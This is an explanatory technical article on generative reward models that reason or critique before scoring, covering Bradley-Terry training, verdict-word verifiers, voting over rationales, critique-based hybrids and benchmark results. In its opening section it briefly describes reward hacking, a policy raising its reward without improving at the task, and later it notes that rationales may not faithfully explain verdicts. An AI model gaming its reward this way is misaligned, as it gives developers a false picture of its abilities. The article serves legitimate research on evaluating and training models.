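# Generative reward models that reason or critique before scoring

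## What a reward model does and what reasoning adds

A reward model judges how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) use reward models to rank responses or to train another model, because they need far more judgments than people can supply. For some tasks, a simple program can check the response by running code against a set of tests or comparing a final number with an answer key. No such check exists for an essay, a piece of medical advice or a proof with no published solution, so a trained reward model has to judge these in place of a human reader.

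The usual reward model reads the prompt and the response once and returns a number. A newer kind writes a critique or a chain of reasoning before giving its verdict, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two responses. The text before the verdict is called the rationale.

### What the judgments are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A developer samples N responses to one prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy, the language model that wrote the responses, but every answer that reaches a user requires N generations and N judgments.

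In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model has learned from human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy usually gets one reward for a whole response. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that this signal is sparse because it doesn't show which of several hundred words earned the score. They also explain that scoring gets harder as training goes on, because the policy drifts towards text unlike the reward model's training data and the reward model has to extrapolate. Where it extrapolates badly, the policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

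*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys data filtering as a third use. A developer generates many worked examples, scores them, and trains only on those that pass.

### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model with its last part swapped out. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe: remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in a linear layer with a single output, the numerical head. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

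P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of only 0.05. A pair in the wrong order therefore changes the weights much more than a pair the model already separates well.

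The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. It also never compares responses to different prompts. This does no harm in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, but it makes a fixed cut-off for data filtering rather unreliable. Developers use cross-entropy instead when each response is marked correct or incorrect, and squared error when people have given ratings.

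*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this goes wrong. It scores three explanations of Schrödinger's cat with an open model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct explanation, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly changed to "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short false one and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

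### The options for a generative one

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts words and uses it to give its verdict. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so it can work through intermediate steps that do not fit in a single pass. In the cat example, it can first write down which phenomenon the thought experiment concerns and then compare that with the response. To check a sum, it can redo the arithmetic. Developers call the model a reasoning reward model if they have trained it to write out these steps before its verdict.

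The verdict can take several forms, and the table shows each one for the short false explanation of the cat. The 4.47 is the measured score, and the other rows are made-up examples.

| Form | What the model writes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Nothing | 4.47 |
| Verdict word | "No" (probability of "Yes": 0.35) | 0.35 |
| Rationale, then verdict word | "The cat illustrates superposition. Entanglement links two particles. Correct? No" (probability of "Yes": 0.04) | 0.04 |
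| Rationale, then written score | "Clear, but it names the wrong phenomenon. Score: 3 out of 10" | 3 |
| Critique, then numerical head | "Short and readable. Entanglement is an error; it should be superposition." | −1.2 |
| Rationale, then choice between two | "Response 1 has the right phenomenon, response 2 does not. Response 1 is better." | Response 1 |

A critique here is a rationale that describes strengths and faults. Researchers classify the hybrid with a critique and a numerical head differently. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls it semi-scalar and treats it as a separate class, while the survey by Liu and colleagues counts it as generative. A model that judges whether a solution is correct, rather than whether people like it, is often called a verifier, whatever its form.

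All rows but the last are pointwise, meaning the model sees one response and scores it. The last is pairwise, meaning the model sees two responses and picks one. Comparing is often easier than scoring, since the differences between two responses show where to look. But a comparison doesn't give either response a score, which reinforcement learning needs. Ranking N responses by comparing every pair also takes N(N−1)/2 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes N. For 16 responses, that is 120 judgments instead of 16. Pairwise judges are also prone to position bias, where the verdict depends on which response comes first. Pointwise judges that write whole-number scores can produce ties, such as when two responses both get 7 out of 10.

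A developer can get any of the text-only forms by prompting an ordinary language model with instructions on how to judge (known as LLM-as-a-judge) or by training a model for the purpose. The numerical head always needs training because an off-the-shelf language model doesn't have one.

An outcome reward model judges a complete response, while a process reward model judges each step of a solution separately. Some scalar rewards need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training then serves as an implicit reward.

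### Four procedures that recur

Self-consistency is the baseline that any judge of solutions ought to beat. A developer samples many solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer, without using a reward model. If five of eight solutions end in 12 and three in 15, self-consistency returns 12 even if the right answer is 15. Best-of-N with a good verifier can still find the 15.

Voting over rationales applies the same idea to the judge. The reward model writes several rationales for one response, say ten, and the developer averages the verdicts. If seven of the ten verdicts are "yes", the score is 0.7. Averaging makes the score less dependent on chance variation in a single rationale, but judging takes ten times as much compute.

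Distillation means training a model on text that a stronger model wrote. Rationales written by people are scarce, so a developer may have a large model write judgments and train a smaller one to imitate them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The first output is 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If every output earns the same reward, none differs from the average, so the rewards provide no training signal. The outputs can be answers to a question, or judgments of an answer if the correct verdict is known.

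### The four benchmarks

Most claims about accuracy in this field rest on a handful of test sets. RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues, was the first to gain wide use. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. One chat subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo responses with ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, so a judge can do well on it by recognising the stronger model's style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among the top models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with worse results after RLHF.

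RM-Bench tests whether reward models can pick the better response without help from style. GPT-4o wrote both responses to each prompt, except for the 284 harmful requests in the safety section, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected response. Each response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score is the average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the rejected response has the more elaborate style. The best model overall in the original paper, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons but 46.6% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

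*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of everyday requests, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Besides pairs, it contains best-of-N lists, where the reward model has to rank one winner above every loser. The labels come from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o came first in the original ranking, but some caution about that result seems wise because GPT-4o is closely related to the model that produced the labels.

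*JudgeBench* tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a difficult question. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. A pairwise judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

| Benchmark | Contents | Chance level |
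|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts: 358 chat, 456 hard chat, 740 safety, 1,431 reasoning (maths and code) | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 529 maths, 441 safety and 228 code prompts, plus chat (183 in the paper's text, 129 in its table) | 50% |
| RMB | 49 scenarios, over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists | 50% on pairs; at most 33% on lists |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs: 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths, 42 coding | 50% for scalar models; 25% for a judge that flips a coin each time |

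Every list in RMB has at least two losers, so random scores put the winner on top at most a third of the time. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues give the chance level as 50% throughout. But a judge that guesses independently in each order must be right both times, which happens a quarter of the time, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. A scalar model avoids this penalty because it gives the same scores in either order, so JudgeBench comparisons between the two kinds somewhat favour the scalar model.

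*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts, most of them new. On nearly all of them, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

### What a builder has to decide

It is not obvious whether a reward model should reason before scoring. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues used the same judging prompt with different models. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but o3-mini's improvement with more effort is good evidence that extra reasoning helps on questions of this kind. However, in the 2025 *RewardBench 2* results, a scalar model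 with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5% as a prompted judge. Gemini did better on the maths section, scoring 89.8% to the scalar model's 77.6%.

Training a model to judge does not guarantee a better judge. JudgeLM-33B, which was trained specifically to judge, scored 35.7% on JudgeBench, well below the 50.9% GPT-4o scored with a plain prompt. But Skywork's trained judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for Llama without that training. Tan and colleagues suspect the training data is at fault, because the usual preference datasets contain few examples hard enough to teach reasoning. To train a judge that reasons, developers need rationales for it to imitate, verdicts reliable enough to reward, or both.

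Reasoning reward models use more computation than scalar ones because they write before scoring. A scalar model reads a response once, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of words about every candidate in best-of-N and every sample in reinforcement learning. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work which found that generating more solutions can be a more efficient use of computation than running a generative reward model over fewer of them.

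The rationale may not be a reliable explanation of the verdict, though people will be tempted to read it as one. A model can reach the right verdict through a false argument, or write a sound critique and then give a score that doesn't follow from it. The four benchmarks measure only whether the verdict is right, so they wouldn't reveal either fault.

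## Scoring with the probability of a verdict word

In August 2024, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, described a verifier with no numerical head in *Generative Verifiers*. They trained Google's open Gemma models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about a solution, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They built a direct verifier, which answers at once, and a reasoning verifier, which writes a rationale first. Later papers often call these GenRM and GenRM-CoT. The scoring rule is still in use, though the models are now obsolete.

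### A word in place of a number

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly speaking these are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) The direct verifier reads the problem x, the solution y and the question I, and its score is

r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The model is trained with standard next-word prediction. The target word is "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, so the loss is −log p(Yes) or −log p(No). Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

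The probability is more useful than the word itself. If the verifier answers "Yes" to 20 of 32 candidate solutions, using the probabilities ranks all 32, including the 20 that would otherwise tie. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which still uses this score as its main baseline, also divides p(Yes) by p(Yes) + p(No) so that probability assigned to other words doesn't affect the score. If "Yes" gets 0.60 and "No" gets 0.30, the score is 0.67.

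There is good evidence for using the probabilities, at least with prompted judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking a model's most likely option with averaging all its options, weighted by probability. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because taking the most likely option often produced ties.

The direct verifier is closer to a scalar one than it looks. A language model computes a raw number z for each word and converts these numbers into probabilities. If nearly all the probability falls on "Yes" and "No", then

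p(Yes) ≈ σ(z_Yes − z_No)

where σ is the same squeezing curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The scalar verifier that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison takes σ of a single raw number and learns from the same correct and incorrect labels with a cross-entropy loss. Both read the solution once and write nothing before scoring, so it would be surprising if one were much better than the other.

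The word form does make it easy to train one model on two jobs. Writing a correct solution is also next-word prediction, so the two losses simply add up:

L = L_verify + λ L_correct

L_verify is the loss on verdicts (and on rationales, if there are any), L_correct is the loss on writing correct solutions, and λ is the weight on L_correct. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/3 for word puzzles and 1/4 for grade-school maths.

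### Writing the rationale first

The reasoning verifier works in two stages. After the instruction "Let's verify step by step", which the formulas abbreviate as S, it samples a rationale v. Then it reads the question I and gives its verdict with the rationale in view:

v ~ p(· | x, y, S)

r_reason(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, S, v, I)

One of the paper's examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save? The bundle costs 2 × $10 × 0.8 = $16, so the three services together cost $26 and Tim saves $34.

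The candidate solution overlooks the word "each" in the problem. It prices the bundle at $10 × 0.8 = $8, gets a total of $18 and concludes that Tim saves $42. Apart from that misreading, its calculations are correct. The scalar verifier scored the solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the bundle's price as $16, marked the step as incorrect and corrected the saving to $34. Its score for the solution, averaged over many rationales, was 0.0015.

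In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that language models "need tokens to think, even for verification". The cable bill example fits this well, since spotting the error takes a short calculation, but it was hand-picked. The paper's other examples show that the scalar verifier can also score correct solutions too low, as when it gives 0.04 to a correct solution of a problem about losing weight.

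### Voting over rationales

A single rationale may contain a slip in arithmetic or just agree with whatever the solution claims, so Zhang and colleagues voted over K of them:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, S, v₁, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, S, v_K, I)]

They used K = 32 unless they said otherwise. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The difference shows up in a made-up case with three solutions and four rationales each:

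| Solution | p(Yes) after each rationale | "Yes" verdicts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.02, 0.95, 0.05, 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.28 |
| B (right) | 0.97, 0.90, 0.15, 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0.74 |
| C (wrong) | 0.55, 0.60, 0.52, 0.05 | 3 of 4 | 0.43 |

If each solution were scored with one randomly chosen rationale, A would beat B in 3 of the 16 possible pairings, when A draws its 0.95 and B draws anything but its 0.97. Averaging puts B clearly ahead. Counting verdicts would also put B ahead of A, but would tie B with C, whose "Yes" verdicts were all close calls.

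Sampling several rationales captures uncertainty that the verdict word's probability after a single rationale misses. Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation narrows a prompted judge's final distribution. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation (with scores rescaled from 0 to 1) was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the model has written an argument, the verdict mostly follows from it, so much of the model's uncertainty lies in which argument it happened to write. Only repeated sampling captures that uncertainty.

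Voting removes chance errors but leaves systematic ones in place. The paper has a good example of this from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A line is given by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t, and the task is to write it as y = mx + b. Solving the first equation gives t = (x − 8)/2, so

y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 = (3/2)x − 12 − 1 = (3/2)x − 13

The candidate solution has the right slope but gives b as −23/2. The scalar verifier scored it 0.827. One rationale from the reasoning verifier found the mistake and reached −13, but the score after voting was 0.438. If all 32 verdicts had been near-certain, that average would mean about 14 rationales accepted the wrong answer.

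Zhang and colleagues present this as an error that their verifier catches, which is true with a cut-off of 0.5. But Best-of-N has no cut-off, so the wrong solution loses only if another candidate scores above 0.438. More votes wouldn't help much, because as K grows the average converges to the model's expected score, whether or not that score is right. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) reports this levelling off in a much stronger verifier. The verifier's accuracy on solutions to the AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 94.5% to about 97.5% with up to 64 rationales per solution and then stopped rising. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases in the model that extra sampling can't remove.

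### How the training rationales were made

To train the reasoning verifier, Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of rationales that reached the right verdict for the right reason. The obvious way to collect them is to ask a language model to check solutions whose correctness is already known, then keep every rationale with the right verdict. This also keeps about half of all random guesses, because there are only two verdicts. If a model writes 1,000 rationales, of which 400 give the real reason and 600 are guesses, about 300 of the guesses will have the right verdict, and they will make up 43% of the 700 rationales kept.

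Their recipe for GSM8K adds a reference solution:

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro writes 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems. A program compares the final answers with the answer key, and up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem go into the training set.
2. The same model grades each solution step by step. Its prompt includes an "Expected Answer", which is another model-written solution that reached the correct result.
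3. Rationales with the wrong verdict are dropped.
4. If half or more of the rationales for a solution disagree with the answer key, all the rationales for that solution go, since the label itself may be wrong. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the program sometimes fails to recognise a correct answer.
5. The verifier trains on the remaining rationales without the reference solution in its input.

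The reference makes grading much easier because the grader can find errors partly by looking for where the two solutions diverge. Withholding it in the last step keeps training consistent with use, when no reference is available. (Some judges are designed to receive a reference at judging time.) Because of this recipe, the trained verifier still writes lines headed "Expected Answer", even though it is not given one. It fills them in with its own working, which is how it arrived at the $16 in the cable problem.

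Both the quality and the number of rationales mattered. Verifiers trained on reference-guided rationales did significantly better than those trained on unguided ones, and training on several rationales per solution worked better than training on one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the variety stops the verifier from learning the errors of any single rationale.

Even so, a correct verdict can come with a bad rationale. In another of the paper's examples, John was twice as old as Jim when a series came out 20 years ago, and John is now 28, so Jim must be 24. The candidate solution says 44. The trained verifier rejects it, but its rationale marks the false equation that led to 44 as correct. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep that rationale. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, later used a stricter filter, which kept a rationale only if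 its judgment of every step matched human labels. They describe this filtering as crucial to their verifier's performance.

### The results in 2024

The main results are for best-of-N with the reasoning verifier. The first number in each pair is the policy's performance with one attempt per problem.

On two word puzzles, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%. One puzzle is to join the last letters of the words in a list, and the other is to sort words alphabetically. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. The verifier came close to matching a perfect verifier, but this is a best case because a program wrote the training rationales without mistakes.

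On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4% when a Gemma 2 verifier with 9 billion parameters scored solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. On MATH, it rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. This transfer from easy training problems to hard test problems, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is probably the most interesting of the three results, since labelled solutions to hard problems are scarce.

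A prompted judge did worse than the trained verifiers, even though it used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than any of the Gemmas, and had 32 votes. Training a verifier was therefore worthwhile for models of that generation.

These numbers say less about reasoning than they seem to, because they compare the reasoning verifier with no verifier at all. A scalar verifier also improves on a single attempt. The paper gives all three figures for the maths subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, again after training on grade-school problems only:

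| MMLU subject | One attempt | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier | Added by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 points |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 points |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 points |

In abstract algebra, 12.1 of the 15.6 points came from using a trained verifier at all. The advantage of reasoning grows with difficulty, as one would expect if harder problems need more working out. But the last two subjects have only 100 test questions each, so a 3-point difference is about three questions.

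The gap on MATH was larger. The reasoning verifier needed five solutions to match what the scalar verifier achieved with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. This comparison leaves out the compute used for verification. At 32 rationales per solution, judging five solutions takes 160 rationales, while the scalar verifier needs 32 single passes. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) counts the compute for both solutions and rationales, and concludes that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of rationales as the budget grows.

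The verifier's scores can also be combined with self-consistency by adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picking the answer with the highest total. On MATH, the reasoning verifier then needed 2.5 times fewer solutions than the scalar verifier to reach the same accuracy. On GSM8K, the combination raised accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.5%.

### Where the gain came from

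The reasoning verifier differs from the scalar one in four ways: it gives its verdict as a word, is also trained to write solutions, reasons, and uses voting. The paper's ablations, experiments that add or remove one ingredient, separate the effects of these differences reasonably well.

Replacing the scalar score with the probability of a verdict word did little by itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the direct verifier as comparable to the scalar one or slightly better, which is roughly what the similar formulas suggest. Adding correct solutions to the training data improved verification on every task, for both the direct and the reasoning verifier, although too large a λ made verification worse. Training on rationales also made the model better at solving problems.

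Generating rationales made the reasoning verifier substantially better than the direct one, even with fewer than 32 votes. On college maths, a single rationale could beat the scalar verifier. On GSM8K, voting overtook a single most-likely rationale within two votes and kept improving with more votes.

The main benefit of training a verifier with next-word prediction is that it lets the verifier reason, so I would not read the paper as evidence that next-word prediction is a better training method in itself.

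The reasoning verifier's advantage may also come partly from richer training data. It learned from rationales whose author had seen a reference solution, while the scalar verifier learned only from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect. The ablations don't separate this effect from the benefit of reasoning at judging time.

Using a verdict word instead of a separate numerical head matters more when the verifier and the policy are the same model. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained a small maths model by reinforcement learning and, in the same run, taught it to answer "Yes" or "No" about its own solutions, without a rationale. Versions with a separate numerical head were worse at both solving problems and judging solutions.

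Their objective also has a λ, but it multiplies the verification term, so a larger value gives judging more weight in training. With GRPO, raising λ increased the model's judging accuracy from about 50% to 80% but reduced its solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, a related algorithm, solving accuracy peaked around λ = 1, where judging accuracy was also high.

### What has replaced these models

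Developers now usually start from a model that already reasons at length. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned such models on 1,000 filtered rationales, and the resulting verifiers beat scalar ones trained on about 100 times as many step labels. Shi and Jin instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verifier whenever its verdict matched the known label. This raised its accuracy on competition problems from 62.5% to 94.5%.

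*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends trained verification to proofs, which have no final answer to compare, and adds a second check on whether the faults named in a critique are real. *FABSVer* (2026) describes joint training, in which a model learns to solve and verify during reinforcement learning, as the typical way to teach self-verification.

The scoring rule itself has outlived the need for special training. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, prompt an off-the-shelf model to grade an attempt on a 20-point scale and average the grades by their probabilities, over K repeated evaluations and C criteria:

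R = (1/CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(grade g) × value(g)

This method is the same as the 2024 voting formula when there is one criterion and two grades, "Yes" worth 1 and "No" worth 0. It was tested on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ordinary whole-number grading produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised accuracy at picking the successful attempt only modestly, from 74.7% to 77.4%.

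Scoring this way requires access to the token probabilities. Some commercial services return them only for the 20 most likely tokens, and others don't return them at all. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for models whose probabilities are unavailable. A simpler option is to sample several verdicts and count them, but this brings back some of the tied scores that using probabilities avoids.

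## Writing a critique and scoring it with a numerical head

A verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" suits questions with a correct answer, but much preference data only records which of two responses a person liked better. In 2024, three research groups kept the numerical head, which learns directly from such pairs, and gave it a critique to read. A model writes a critique c of the response, and the head computes a score r(x, y, c) from the prompt, the response and the critique together. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added on each side:

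L_pref = −log σ(r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋))

Here y₊ is the chosen response, y₋ is the rejected one, and c₊ and c₋ are their critiques. Each critique covers a single response, so the judging is pointwise.

### Critiques from a separate model

In the simplest version, a separate model writes the critique. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) prompted six language models to write a short paragraph about how helpful and correct each response was. They placed the paragraph after the response and trained reward models on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. For each reward model, the same language model wrote the critiques for training and testing.

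The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for three starting models, as a plain average of the benchmark's four sections.

| Critic | Llama 2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 56.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Command R+ | 54.7% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0% | 68.0% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped all three reward models, but the weakest critic made the Llama reward model worse overall. With that critic's critiques, accuracy rose from 20% to 57% on ordinary chat but fell from 64% to 49% on hard chat, from 60% to 39% on safety and from 55% to 43% on reasoning. An automatic check of the critics' factual accuracy gave Llama 2 7B Chat a precision of 63% and Command R+ a precision of 77%.

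Command R had already been trained on a lot of preference data, and five of the six critics lowered its average. Critiques from Command R+, a much larger model from the same company, cut its accuracy on reasoning from 90% to 73%. On PandaLM, a separate set of 762 comparisons with human labels, all six critics lowered accuracy, from 63% without critiques to at most 55% with them. A reward model that already judges well can evidently lose more from a critic's mistakes than it gains from its correct remarks.

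Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with high-quality critiques is as useful for training as about 40 pairs without them. The estimate is rough because it comes from models trained on so little data that they did worse than guessing on ordinary chat. With Command R+ as the critic, the advantage of adding critiques had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs. The critic also has to run whenever the reward model scores a response, which takes a lot of compute if the critic is the larger model.

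### A model that writes its own critiques

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a single model with one head that predicts words and another that outputs a numerical score. The first head writes a critique of the response, and the second then scores the response based on both the response and the critique. Once trained, the model needs no outside critic.

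For training data, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. A far larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, picked the better response and wrote a critique of each. Its instructions for the critiques ruled out numerical scores. Training then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to write critiques like the supplied ones, using next-word prediction.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response in the training data, and replace the supplied critiques with these.
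3. Attach a numerical head and train the whole model on L_pref + λ L_critique, where L_critique is the next-word loss on the self-written critiques.

The second term in step 3 preserves the model's ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The best λ was 5/4 for the 8B model and 3/4 for the 70B model.

Step 2 looks like a mistake, because it throws away good critiques and puts worse ones in their place. But the worse ones are what the head will read in use. Suppose that exactly one of two critiques reports an error, and that the response without a reported error is the better one with probability q. If the head has nothing else to go on, L_pref is lowest when the gap between the two scores is

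log(q / (1 − q))

With made-up accuracies of 95% for the large model's error reports and 70% for the small model's, the best gap is 2.9 for the large model and 0.85 for the small one. A head trained on the supplied critiques would therefore give far too much weight to the small model's error reports, and a false report could outweigh the evidence the head gets from the response itself.

Ankner and colleagues tested this by training a second version of the head on the supplied critiques. The table shows the difference from a scalar model in percentage points. The rows for supplied critiques show the gains minus the losses that the paper reports.

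| Test | Critiques used to train the head | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Self-written | +4.65 | +5.84 |
| RewardBench | Supplied | −0.95 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 | Self-written | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| Best-of-16 | Supplied | −1.47 | −0.67 |

With supplied critiques, the hybrid did worse than a scalar model in three of the four comparisons, so step 2 is necessary.

The best-of-16 rows give win rates on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. Each reward model chose one of 16 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Llama 3.1 405B compared that choice with a response from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Because the 405B model also supplied the training labels and critiques, the test partly measures agreement with that model. The scalar model was trained on the same labels but not the critiques, so richer training data may explain part of the gain, as with the 2024 verifiers.

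Averaging the score over several critiques helped much less than voting had helped those verifiers. With up to 16 critiques per response, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section rose by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. The other sections and the best-of-N results on ArenaHard didn't improve. Even within reasoning, the 8B model gained consistently only on responses of one or two sentences. On longer ones, its accuracy fell once it averaged more than eight critiques. This may seem surprising, since a single critique has more chances to miss something in a long solution. Perhaps the critiques of long solutions tend to share the same mistakes.

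### Filtering the critiques

CLoud still needs a stronger model to write the first critiques, and a developer whose own model is already the strongest available doesn't have one. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first released in November 2024) removes this requirement with a method called Critic-RM.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. To check the critiques against the human labels, a pair stays in the training data only if the chosen response has the higher average score. The same model then refines the remaining critiques, either by merging them into summaries or by grading them and keeping the best two. The 1-to-10 scores are used only to filter the pairs, and a numerical head trained on the pairs gives the final score.

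This filter discards the pairs that the model judges wrongly, which probably include many of the hardest. The remaining critiques are also likely to be more reliable than those the model will write once it is in use, so some of the mismatch that CLoud was designed to remove may return.

The two losses also need different amounts of training. Critique writing improves with several passes over varied examples, while reward models often overfit after one. Yu and colleagues therefore train for two passes. The first pass uses only the critique loss. During the second, the weight of the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight of the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Keeping the weights constant, or training the head first, gave worse results.

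They also retrained the earlier designs on their own preference data, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which makes this the fairest comparison of the three hybrids. The scores are from RewardBench:

| Reward model | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critiques from a separate model | 76.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
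| CLoud | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

The paper reports that Critic-RM improves on the scalar model by 3.7% to 4.7%, but these are relative figures. The absolute gain is 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points, and the largest part of it comes from safety.

CLoud beat the scalar model by only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in its original 70B test, and did slightly worse on reasoning. The scalar model in the original test scored roughly 77%, which left much more room for improvement. This fits the Command R results, where critiques added little or did harm when the reward model was already good. A builder with a strong scalar model will probably gain a few points at most from this design, and only with careful filtering.

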